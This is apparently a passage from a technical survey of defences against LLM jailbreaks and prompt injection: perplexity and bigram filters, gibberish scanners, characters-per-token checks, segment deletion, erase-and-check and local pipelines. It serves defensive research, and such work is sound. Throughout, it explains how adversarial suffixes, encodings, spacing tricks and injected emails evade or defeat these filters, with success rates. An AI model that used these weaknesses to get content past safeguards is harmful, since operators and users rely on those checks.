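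The researchers then made the search for suffixes reward low perplexity as well as compliance. Almost all the new attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed filter. At that setting, the models complied about as often as they did without a suffix. In another test with suffixes of different lengths, between 17% and 32% passed the filter with a 10-token window.

These results apply to the search methods of 2023, which could not easily produce a suffix that was both effective and predictable. Yi and colleagues describe later methods that could do so.

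The whole-prompt filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. One reason may be the threshold, which was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. Those requests are short, fluent sentences of a similar form, so more varied prompts can easily exceed it.

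Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject about one in ten harmless prompts. They suggested using the filter to select prompts for other defences, such as paraphrasing, so that users whose prompts were wrongly flagged would still get an answer.

### Google's test on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will retrieve, such as an email the user wants summarised. The filter calculated the perplexity of the retrieved email only, so the rest of the conversation could not dilute the score.

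One of the attacks, called Beam Search, produced unreadable strings of tokens. The table shows how many of these the filter detected.

| Attack | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Developed on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Developed on Gemma 2, used on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 0.56% |

A 20-token window worked best of the sizes the researchers tried. It detected 81% of the attacks with no false positives, and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. These percentages would fit 17 and 19 attacks out of 21, so the test may have been small.

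The filter did poorly against attacks written in natural language, although the paper gives no detection rates for them. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0, the researchers set the threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack methods in that test wrote readable text, which lacks the sudden increase in perplexity that a windowed filter detects.

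Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. They measured false positive rates on harmless emails, so the table may underestimate the rate for a service that handles a lot of code. An operator could set a separate threshold for code, based on a sample of harmless programs. The filter would then need to recognise code reliably, because an attacker could benefit if gibberish were classified as code and judged by the more lenient threshold.

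### Counting pairs of tokens

Perplexity does not require a neural network. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) calculated it from a table of bigrams, in this case pairs of tokens rather than words. They counted the pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, program code and other text. If C is the number of times a token or pair occurs, the probability that token b follows token a is

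P(b | a) = C(a b) / C(a).

The program adds 1 to the count of every pair to avoid probabilities of zero. It then looks up the pairs in each window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, and calculates

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

A prompt passes only if every window scores below 38,276. The researchers used Llama 2's tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens. A model that guessed among them at random would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, so the filter rejects a window only if the bigram model predicts it worse than random guessing would.

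Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in 1,000 and a pair missing from the data has a probability of one in a billion. A window with one missing pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes the filter, but a second missing pair raises the perplexity to about 52,000, and the filter flags the window. The program can show the operator which pairs were responsible, whereas a perplexity computed by a neural network is harder to explain.

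Boreiko and colleagues chose the high threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text they had set aside would pass, and 99.9% of prompts from a separate collection of instructions passed too. But a bigram filter cannot detect an error that depends on words that aren't adjacent. "Please send there port today" could easily pass, because "send there", "there port" and "port today" all probably occur somewhere in a trillion tokens.

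The researchers built the filter mainly to compare attacks under the same conditions. It blocked the two gibberish attacks in their original form, but was much less effective once the researchers adapted the attacks to it. Across ten open models, the filter lowered the stronger attack's average success rate only from 89% to 82%, and the weaker one's from 28% to 24%. Three attacks designed to produce more fluent text had lower success rates without the filter, and it reduced them by at most three percentage points.

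Boreiko and colleagues argue that the earlier tests by Jain and colleagues gave a false sense of security because the adapted attacks were weak. But the earlier filter was also stricter. It rejected almost 9% of harmless prompts, while the bigram filter rejects only about 0.1%, so it leaves an attacker far more prompts that can pass.

### Gibberish scanners

A gibberish scanner is a classifier trained to recognise nonsense. Like the acceptability classifiers used for grammar, it gives each text a single score. LLM Guard, a toolkit for checking prompts, includes one.

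Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested it in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacks added words to a model's standing instructions to make it report less confidence in its answers to quiz questions, rather than to obtain forbidden answers. One version used a string of random-looking words and another used more natural wording. The study had nine settings, which combined three sets of questions with three ways of asking for the model's confidence.

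| Detector | Added words | Attacks caught, lowest to highest | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Random-looking | 86.3–100% | not reported |
| Perplexity filter | More natural | 0–74.5% | 0% |
| LLM Guard gibberish scanner | More natural | 0–100% | 0–12.4% |
| GPT-4, asked to find gibberish or manipulation | More natural | 0–24.1% | 0–18.7% |

At its default threshold of 0.9, the gibberish scanner caught none of the attacks in five of the nine settings and all of them in one. In the other three, it caught between 20.5% and 37.7%. The extreme results may have occurred because the scanner received the standing instructions, an example and the question together. Most of that text stayed the same within a setting, so nearly every prompt could fall on the same side of the threshold. The results may therefore provide little more evidence than nine separate trials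 would.

The test was also unfavourable to the scanner, because Obadinma and Zhu did not report the scanner's results on the random-looking words, which are closer to what it should detect. The perplexity filter had an advantage, because the researchers chose its threshold separately for each setting so that it flagged no harmless prompts in their data. GPT-4's results are not directly comparable with those of the other detectors, because it protected a different model.

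### Characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter uses only a tokenizer. Because byte-pair encoding creates long tokens only for common strings, the tokenizer splits an enciphered word such as "sohdvh" ("please") into short pieces. The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low.

For the 613-character passage mentioned earlier, the result with GPT-4o's tokenizer is 613 / 128 = 4.79 for the original and 613 / 294 = 2.09 for the enciphered version. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter accepts the original and flags the enciphered version.

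Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64, with shifted letters, backwards, and with digits in place of some letters. This gave them about 100,000 encoded prompts, which they tested with the tokenizers of four language models.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary (tokens) | Threshold | Accuracy on all prompts | Accuracy on reversed text |
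|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Accuracy on all prompts can hide false alarms because encoded prompts outnumber harmless ones by about five to one. The results for individual encodings are more informative because each covers equal numbers of original and encoded prompts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for every encoding except reversed text, most likely because the filter caught almost all the encoded prompts and wrongly flagged the same few originals each time. If so, the false positive rate was twice the error rate, or about 0.8%. The same calculation gives 0.8% for Qwen 3, 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. At these rates, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag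 between 4,000 and 12,000 of them.

Zychlinski and Kainan describe no separate test data, so they seem to have chosen the thresholds and measured the accuracy on the same prompts. This probably made little difference to the results, because each threshold is a single number based on about 120,000 prompts. Other harmless prompts might score differently, which is a greater concern. Nearly 60% of the originals came from two datasets, one about the video game Dota 2 and the other about a science exhibit. A chatbot's users may send more code, web addresses and very short messages.

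The researchers also compared their measure with perplexity, using three language models with between 270 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The perplexities of original and encoded prompts overlapped, but adding characters per token clearly separated the two groups. The overlap may be partly because an unusual encoding can still be predictable. In binary text, for example, once the pattern is established, the next digit can only be one of two. The researchers present the comparison in graphs without error rates, so it does not show how many more attacks an operator would catch.

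### Mixed prompts and altered spacing

The test encoded whole prompts, but an attacker can disguise part of a prompt and leave the rest in plain English, which raises the average number of characters per token. A prompt containing both versions of the passage above would have 1,226 characters and about 422 tokens, or 2.91 characters per token. This is just below the threshold of 2.92, and a little more plain text would bring it above.

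As with perplexity, a sliding window can find the disguised part of a text. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with one mixed text and a window of five tokens, but they don't report detection or false positive rates for the sliding-window method. Their evidence that the filter works on short texts comes from complete prompts, some only about three tokens long. A long prompt contains hundreds of overlapping windows, and each could cause a false alarm.

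Short ordinary words alone can cause a false positive. "Is it up to us?" has 15 characters and probably six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. That is 2.5 characters per token, below all four thresholds. A longer window would reduce such errors but could miss a short disguised passage.

The researchers did not test missing, added or misplaced spaces. The next table estimates how the filter would treat "please send the report today". Slashes separate the likely tokens, though a real tokenizer may split some words differently. Spaces count as characters, and tokenizers usually attach them to the following word.

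| Version | Likely tokens | Characters / tokens | Result | Below 2.92? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | please / send / the / report / today | 28 / 5 | 5.6 | no |
| Spaces removed | pleas / es / end / there / port / today | 24 / 6 | 4.0 | no |
| Spaces misplaced | ple / a / ses / end / there / port / today | 28 / 7 | 4.0 | no |
| Letters swapped | pl / ae / se / s / ned / the / re / prot / today | 28 / 9 | 3.1 | no |
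| Digits for letters | pl / 3 / ase / s / 3 / nd / the / r / 3 / port / t / 0 / day | 28 / 13 | 2.2 | yes |
| Letters spaced apart | p / l / e / a / s / e and so on | 47 / 24 | 2.0 | yes |

Spacing the letters apart puts almost every letter in its own token with the space before it, so the filter should detect this disguise easily. Removing the spaces has much less effect, because the text still splits into long tokens such as "there" and "today". The joined sentence would need at least nine tokens to fall below any of the four thresholds, so it would probably pass the filter, even though a guard classifier might misclassify it.

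Joined text therefore still needs a word segmenter. A simple check for very long strings of letters can trigger the segmenter, with exceptions for web addresses and languages that do not use spaces. The estimate for the swapped letters is so close to the threshold that the result could differ between tokenizers.

The filter should measure the prompt before any cleaning, because repairs remove the evidence it relies on. An operator can then measure the repaired prompt and compare the two results. In the example, joining the spaced letters and segmenting them raises the result from 2.0 to 5.6. A large increase suggests that the repair recovered ordinary words, whereas repairing a product code or a line of mathematics would usually change the result little. No one seems to have published a test of how well this comparison separates disguised prompts from harmless ones.

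### Text in Chinese and Arabic

A Chinese character often represents a whole syllable or word, and one token may contain only one or two characters. Ordinary Chinese text can therefore have as few characters per token as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan found the same problem with Arabic, so they added a step that uses a second tokenizer, from the 2019 model GPT-2, to identify such text.

GPT-2's tokenizer was trained mainly on English, so it splits most Chinese characters into bytes, the smaller units in which computers store text, and often needs several tokens for one character. The three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?") become six tokens. The program converts each token back into text separately and adds up the lengths. A token that contains only part of a character still produces at least one symbol, usually a mark for unreadable data, so the total is at least six, twice the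 length of the original text.

For plain English text, encoded or not, the total equals the original length, so the ratio is 1. The program can apply the characters-per-token threshold when the ratio is 1 and treat the text as another script when the ratio is higher.

Taken literally, this rule is too sensitive. One emoji can also take several GPT-2 tokens, which would push the ratio of an English message slightly above 1. If the program then skipped the threshold for the whole message, it would leave the English part unchecked. Dividing the message by script and measuring each part separately would be safer. Unicode records the script of every character, so a program can divide the message without GPT-2.

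The extra step identifies the script but does not detect disguised text written in it. Zychlinski and Kainan left out reversed Chinese and enciphered Arabic because they found no concrete evidence that such attacks work. They also tested no other language written in the Latin alphabet. Finnish and Zulu would mostly pass through the second tokenizer like English, but their words were probably rarer in the training data and may split into shorter tokens. An operator whose users write in these languages would need to measure a sample of their ordinary messages before choosing a threshold.

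## Dividing a prompt into segments and removing the suspicious ones

A short piece of gibberish barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt, or any other score that a detector averages over the whole text. A sliding window isolates the gibberish, but it has a fixed length and often begins or ends in the middle of a sentence. A program that instead divides the prompt into sentences or similar segments can judge each one separately, delete the suspicious ones and keep the rest as readable text.

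### Finding sentences without punctuation

A program that splits text at full stops would miss the boundary in "please send the report today ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ". In *Segment Any Text*, Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues (2024) trained a model that relies less on punctuation. It learned to predict line breaks in web text in 85 languages. They removed all punctuation and capitalisation from a tenth of the training samples, so the model had to rely on the words.

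They trained one version further on text already divided into sentences. About a third of the text was clean, a third had no punctuation or capitals, and a third had random errors such as doubled punctuation or missing spaces between sentences.

The largest model of this version divided 92.5% of clean sentence pairs perfectly, but only 41.7% of pairs from speeches without punctuation or capitals. Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, divided 66.9% of the speech pairs perfectly. However, general models often change the text they are supposed to divide, so they are risky to use as a filter. None of these tests included gibberish, so they show only that boundaries are much harder to find without punctuation and capitals.

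### Adversarial Suffix Filtering

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses this model as the first step of a defence against adversarial suffixes. A BERT-based classifier then labels each segment 1 if it seems to belong to a suffix and 0 otherwise. The table uses invented labels to show how the process might work on a harmless prompt.

| Segment | First label | After smoothing |
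|---|---|---|
| Hello. | 0 | 0 |
| Ref. QX-7741/b. | 1 | 0 |
| Please send the report today. | 0 | 0 |
| ]] lamp;; vora | 1 | 1 |
| {= tickQ | 1 | 1 |

The smoothing step changes a single 1 between two 0s to 0, which keeps the reference number in this example from being removed. Khachaturov and Mullins argue that a suffix rarely works when ordinary text surrounds it, so an isolated 1 is usually a mistake. An optional setting also changes a single 0 between two 1s to 1.

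The program also exempts any segment containing only the word "question" or "answer". Benchmarks for language models often use these words as labels, so the exemption may matter more there than in ordinary conversations. Finally, the program either deletes the segments still labelled 1 and joins the rest, or reports the prompt so that the operator can decide what to do.

To train the classifier, Khachaturov and Mullins collected 419,429 different suffixes, produced by an automated search and by language models trained to write them. They attached each suffix to a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 harmless instructions, separated by only a space. They used about 70% of the data for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the classifier and 15% for the final test, where it reached an F1 score of 98.4%.

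### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

Khachaturov and Mullins then tested the whole defence on harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. They generated 20 suffixes for each request and counted the attack as successful if any worked. The two rows for Llama 2 use different suffix generators.

| Model | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
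| Llama 2 7B, older generator | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, newer generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the defence reduces attack success to below 4%, but the rate for GPT-3.5 is 16.9%. The measure is strict, though, because it counts an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts works. If the attempts were independent, each suffix would have worked less than 1% of the time.

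Khachaturov and Mullins attribute the result for GPT-3.5 to the model's weak safety training. In one failure, the filter deleted most of the suffix but left two ordinary-looking words, which were enough to make the model comply. GPT-3.5 also answered 2.7% of the harmful requests without any suffix. The researchers left out Vicuna because it answered 53.5% of the requests without one. The filter cannot protect such a model, because a plain harmful request contains no suffix to delete.

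The filter removed the suffix completely and left the original request intact in 76.4% of cases. In another 2.9%, it returned an empty prompt. In the remaining fifth, it must have kept part of the suffix, removed part of the request, or both.

The filter also worked against two attacks designed to pass perplexity filters. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, it reduced one attack's success rate from 80% to 18% and the other's from 78% to 16%. But all the suffixes in these tests came from the same family of generators that produced much of the training data. The results are therefore little evidence of how the filter would handle new kinds of suffix, and the classifier may well miss one that consists of readable sentences.

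Khachaturov and Mullins ran standard tests with and without the filter to measure its effect on honest users. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −1.5% | −0.5% | +0.7% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | −0.6% | +0.8% | −1.0% |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | −0.3% | −0.2% | not tested |
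| Choosing the end of a description (HellaSwag) | −3.0% | −3.4% | not tested |
| Choosing a word for a blank (WinoGrande) | −3.9% | −5.1% | not tested |

The researchers consider these losses minimal, which is fair for the first three tasks. The last two use unfinished text, which a classifier trained on complete instructions may flag as suspicious. Accuracy can also hide wrong deletions, because a model can still answer correctly without the deleted segment. In WinoGrande, which offers two choices, a random guess is right half the time. The paper doesn't report how often the filter deleted something from a harmless prompt.

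The filter's two models together have 387 million parameters and need 1.7 GB of graphics memory. Khachaturov and Mullins call the delay negligible but don't give a time in seconds. Frohmann and colleagues report that a smaller, three-layer version of the segmentation model divides 1,000 sentences in about half a second on a consumer graphics card. The filter uses a twelve-layer version, so if the time grows in proportion to the number of layers, segmentation takes about two milliseconds per sentence, and the classifier takes additional time.

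### Boundaries in the wrong place

A wrong boundary can make the filter delete part of the request or keep part of the suffix. A slash marks the boundary in the table.

| Segments | What remains after deletion |
|---|---|
| please send the report today / ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ | please send the report today |
| please send the / report today ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ | please send the |
| please send the report today ]] lamp;; / vora {= tickQ | nothing, or "please send the report today ]] lamp;;" |
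| please send the report today ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ (no boundary) | nothing, or the whole prompt |

In the last two rows, the result depends on how the classifier labels a segment that contains parts of both the request and the suffix. During training, Khachaturov and Mullins labelled every such segment as part of the suffix. The filter therefore tends to delete too much, which is safer for the operator but worse for an honest user.

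Shorter segments are less likely to mix adversarial and ordinary text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *PromptLocate*, for instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Their program first divides the document into sentences, then compares the embeddings of neighbouring words and adds a boundary wherever two words are sufficiently dissimilar. When the hidden text was at a random position, 72% of the segments that contained any of it contained nothing else, compared with 55% when using sentence boundaries alone.

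But a short segment may contain too little evidence to judge. A detector that rarely made mistakes on whole documents missed 81% of the contaminated segments when it judged them one at a time. After further training on partial texts, it still missed 63%.

Jia and colleagues solve this by judging segments in groups. Their program finds the shortest opening part of the document that the detector flags and marks the last segment of that part as contaminated. It then sets this segment aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. A separate step finds hidden text that contains no instruction, by checking whether it makes the following text harder to predict.

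Each test set contained ten product reviews, three of which held parts of a single hidden instruction. When the retrained detector judged each review separately, it wrongly flagged 44% of the clean reviews and missed 32% of the contaminated ones. With the group method, these figures fell to 1% and 2%. The full method takes about 11 seconds per document on a workstation graphics card, so it suits documents that another detector has already flagged. Adversarial Suffix Filtering is much simpler, but its classifier judges each segment separately, and only the smoothing step takes neighbouring segments into account.

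### What deletion assumes

Deleting a suspicious segment works only if the rest of the prompt contains the whole request in readable form, and the main model or a guard classifier in front of it refuses the request if it is harmful. A disguised request fails the first condition, unlike a plain request with a gibberish suffix.

In the prompt "Good morning. Pl3ase s3nd the r3port t0day. Thank you.", only the middle sentence is disguised. If a filter deletes that sentence, the main model receives only a greeting and thanks. The default smoothing in Adversarial Suffix Filtering instead cancels the flag on the middle sentence because it is isolated, so the disguised request passes through unchanged. The classifier might also fail to flag the sentence, because it learned to recognise suffixes and not misspelled requests.

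Deletion can reverse the meaning of a prompt. "Send the report to everyone. Exc3pt Ann4." becomes "Send the report to everyone." if the filter removes the second segment. To avoid this, an operator can first try to restore the characters and word boundaries of a flagged segment, and delete it only if it remains unreadable. If the segment might still contain part of the request, asking the user to rephrase it is safer than deleting it silently.

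Deletion suits third-party documents better, because the user's request is separate and stays intact. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to find any injected instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as an email. A program then searches for the words the model returned, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the matching passage.

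Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the filter, they succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the filter wrongly flagged less than 1% of the clean material. During attacks, the agent also completed between 68.7% and 76.4% of its users' tasks, up from 64.3%. Rejecting the whole email would also have stopped the attack, but then the agent could not have summarised it.

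The older GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11.2% of the clean material. With it as the filter, the agent completed 51.4% of its tasks, fewer than with no defence. The benefit of deletion therefore depends on how accurately the filter finds the text to remove.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use deletion to find a harmful request disguised by a suffix, without having to decide where the suffix begins. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to a limit of d tokens, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the whole prompt. It never passes a shortened version to the main model.

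Suppose "please send the report today" is a forbidden request and an attacker adds three tokens to it. Once those three tokens are deleted, the filter receives the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the added tokens are.

This reasoning gives a guarantee. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter labels prompt P harmful and 0 otherwise, and let E(P) be the same for erase-and-check. For every suffix s of at most d tokens,

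average of E(P + s) ≥ average of F(P),

where both averages cover the same set of harmful requests. Researchers can therefore calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks. They only need to test the filter on plain harmful requests.

Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to catch at least 92% of these requests on average, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, detected all 120 requests held out from its training data. The guarantee doesn't cover longer suffixes or requests that the filter fails to recognise as harmful in plain form.

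Each additional check can also cause a false alarm. A harmless request such as "explain how to kill a process on Linux" may look dangerous when the program shortens it to "explain how to kill". With a limit of 20 tokens, Llama 2 accepted 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT 98%. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce such errors.

The method needs at most d + 1 checks for a suffix. That number rises quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, as the table shows for a 100-token prompt.

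| Where the added tokens may be | Limit | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 tokens | about 1.27 billion |

Even on harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, DistilBERT running on a data-centre graphics card took 28 seconds per prompt to check for six scattered tokens. It took 0.3 seconds to check for a single block of up to 20 tokens.

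Kumar and colleagues also tested faster methods that offer no guarantee. When the DistilBERT filter checked only the full prompt, 20-token suffixes designed to mislead it got every harmful request past it. Also checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the attacks in less than 0.03 seconds. Another method repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's estimate of harm, and it caught over 94% of the attacks after nine deletions.

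Erase-and-check runs its repeated checks only on a separate filter, which can be small, although Khachaturov and Mullins criticise it for running the protected model many times. More importantly, erase-and-check looks for a harmful request, while Adversarial Suffix Filtering looks for abnormal text and relies on the protected model to refuse what remains. Erase-and-check can therefore reject a harmful request even if the protected model would have answered it.

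Neither method restores a disguised request, because deleting text cannot turn "reprot" into "report". The guarantee therefore applies only if the request was readable before the attacker added anything.

An operator could reduce the computation erase-and-check requires by deleting whole segments from the end instead of single tokens. A prompt with ten segments would then need at most ten checks, however long the suffix was. But the guarantee would hold only if a segment boundary fell exactly where the suffix began.

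## Running the checks without external services

Almost all of the checks described so far can run on a computer the operator controls. The exceptions send the text over a network to an external service, a program that another party runs. For example, Yang and colleagues' decoding layer sends Zulu prompts to Google for translation.

### Reasons for and against local checks

An external filter receives every prompt in full, including any medical details, unpublished documents or passwords it contains. A local check keeps the text on the operator's machine. The operator also avoids the provider's request limits and outages, as well as the delay of sending each prompt over a network, and can decide when to install a new version.

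Google's withdrawal of Perspective API, the toxicity service that Kahu and Ahuja tested, shows the risk of depending on a provider. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. A filter that still relies on the service after that date will get no scores, and it will accept every prompt if its developer chose to accept prompts whenever the service fails to respond.

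Google had also changed the service without warning. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. It cites a 2023 test in which other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed in the other direction, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An operator with a fixed threshold could have lost about half its flags on similar text.

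The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A local program can have such a limit too, but an operator who keeps the same version needs to test for it only once.

Hosted systems also have advantages. A provider can respond to a new disguise once for all its customers, whereas an operator running local checks has to install every update. Hartmann and colleagues think it was reasonable for Jigsaw to retrain its model, since slurs and coded language change, and object only to its doing so secretly. They also report that Perspective API detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, although all of them did poorly.

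A provider can also afford larger models and faster hardware. Perspective API offered a response time of 100 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 3 took 333 milliseconds per prompt in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A local check is therefore faster only if the model is small enough for the operator's hardware.

### LanguageTool's public interface and local server

A filter cannot use the free interface that lets anyone send text to LanguageTool over the internet. LanguageTool's *Public HTTP Proofreading API* prohibits automated requests and directs developers to set up their own server or buy an account instead. It also limits each IP address to 20 requests and 75 KB of text per minute, while a service with a million prompts a day would need about 700 requests per minute.

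LanguageTool's free interface has no guaranteed availability, and the company installs new versions without warning. The standard paid plan allows 80 requests per minute, which is still far too few for such a service. For the paid interface, LanguageTool promises not to store texts and keeps its servers in Germany, but they still leave the operator's machine.

An operator can run LanguageTool locally by downloading it and starting its built-in server. Other computers cannot reach this server unless the operator allows it with a separate option, according to LanguageTool's setup instructions. According to a reply in an undated forum thread, *Web application or standalone*, the downloaded version does not contact any server on the internet. An operator can ensure this by blocking the program's network access.

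The local server may find fewer errors than the public one. The public interface can include rules missing from the open-source version. According to the forum post *LanguageTool without ngram data*, LanguageTool's website also always uses n-gram data (counts of short word sequences), but most people who download the program do not install this data.

LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* explains the method with the sentence "This is there last chance to escape." The program compares the probabilities of "This is there", "is there last" and "there last chance" with those of the same sequences containing "their". If the sequences with "their" are more probable, it reports an error. It checks only listed pairs of commonly confused words, so it would not detect that "there port" was originally "the report".

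The data are available for English, German, French and Spanish. The English download is 8.35 GB and unpacks to about 14 GB, according to the documentation for Cloudron, a platform for running applications on one's own server. LanguageTool recommends a solid-state drive because the program can become much slower without one.

A filter can probably do without the n-gram data, which mostly helps catch confused words such as "there" and "their". Honest writers often make these mistakes, so a detector that counts only rare errors would ignore them. Hand-written rules already find errors such as "to compared" and "a reports" without an extra download.

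### Calling LanguageTool from Python

Developers who write their filter in Python can use language_tool_python, a free package that passes text to LanguageTool and returns the errors. They can set up the package to send the text to any of three places.

| Setting | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| `LanguageTool("en-US")` | A server that the package starts on the same machine |
| `LanguageTool("en-US", remote_server=...)` | The address the developer supplies |
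| `LanguageToolPublicAPI("en-US")` | LanguageTool's public interface |

The first setting keeps prompts local but needs the internet once. According to language_tool_python's *Installation and quick start*, the package downloads LanguageTool on first use. On a machine without internet, the developer has to copy the files there beforehand and set `LTP_JAR_DIR_PATH` to their location. The machine also needs Java (version 17 or later for current versions of LanguageTool).

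By default, the package downloads version 6.8 of LanguageTool and compares the file with a stored cryptographic fingerprint. A developer can choose another version by number. With the option "latest", the package downloads the newest development version, so two machines set up on different days may report different errors.

The package can also correct a text, but it applies LanguageTool's first suggestion for every error, which may be wrong. In an example from language_tool_python's reference pages, the first suggestion for "noot" in "This is noot okay" is "newt" and the second is "not", so automatic correction would produce "This is newt okay". A filter should use LanguageTool only to find errors and leave corrections to a program that uses the neighbouring words to choose a replacement.

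Other components can also download files on first use. Software that loads models from Hugging Face usually does, but WordSegment's package includes its word lists.

### What each component needs

The table lists each component's requirements. Entries marked "est." are estimated from the number of words, lookups or parameters, assuming two bytes per parameter for language models and four for BERT-size classifiers. The other figures come from documentation and papers.

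| Component | Disk and memory | Delay for a short prompt | Licence | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alike characters | under 1 MB (est.) | under 1 ms (est.) | Unicode License | yes |
| Word-frequency list (WordSegment) | 10 MB on disk, 100 MB in memory (est.) | 1–10 ms (est.) | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Spelling corrector | can share the word list | under 1 ms per word for one edit, up to 100 ms for two (est.) | varies | yes |
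| LanguageTool | 200 MB on disk, plus 14 GB for English n-gram data; at least 0.7 GB in memory | no measurement for prompts | LGPL 2.1 | after download |
| Tokenizer, for characters per token | a few dozen MB at most (est.) | under 1 ms (est.) | varies | after download |
| Small language model for perplexity (270 million to 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.5–3.4 GB (est.) | 10–100 ms on a graphics card (est.) | varies | after download |
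| BERT-size classifier (185 to 395 million parameters) | 0.7–1.6 GB (est.) | about 20 ms | varies | after download |
| Large model as corrector or judge (8 to 12 billion parameters) | 16–24 GB (est.) | 0.3 seconds to several seconds | varies | after download |

The figures for LanguageTool are the least certain. The 200 MB figure comes from the documentation of an older version of language_tool_python. The 0.7 GB memory figure is for a server with the English n-gram data and comes from *LanguageTool*, a short guide one user posted on GitHub.

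The developer of Harper, a competing program, says that LanguageTool needed gigabytes of memory and took several seconds to check a document of moderate length. He claims that Harper takes milliseconds and uses less than a fiftieth of the memory. Because he is comparing his own program with a competitor, operators should time both on their own prompts. Harper also runs offline, but it checks only English. LinuxLinks' *Harper* lists its licence as Apache 2.0.

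Licences matter most to companies that distribute their software. The package language_tool_python uses the GPL 3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a program built on it to release that program's source code under the same licence. A developer can avoid this requirement by sending requests directly to the local LanguageTool server. Some large models also have their own conditions of use.

### Assembling the pipeline

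The program below combines these components. It makes uncertain repairs only in an extra copy, and the main model receives the user's text with only invisible characters removed.

```
function check(prompt):
    visible = remove_invisible_characters(prompt)

    copy = fold_lookalikes(NFKC(visible))
    copy = decode_hidden_text(copy)
    copy = digits_to_letters(copy)
    copy = restore_word_boundaries(copy)
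    copy = correct_spelling(copy)

    odd_before = is_odd(prompt)
    odd_after  = is_odd(copy)
    errors     = count_selected_grammar_errors(copy)

    if guard(visible) == "unsafe" or guard(copy) == "unsafe":
        return "block"
    if (odd_before and odd_after) or errors > error_limit:
        return "review"
    return "allow", visible
```

The function `is_odd` flags text that has too few characters per token or contains a window whose perplexity is too high. If only the original is odd, the repairs have probably recovered ordinary words, which the guard has already checked. If only the repaired copy is odd, a repair has probably gone wrong, but the guard has also checked the original. If both are odd, the repairs have not produced ordinary text. The prompt may contain an adversarial suffix, or it may be program code or a language that the dictionary doesn't cover.

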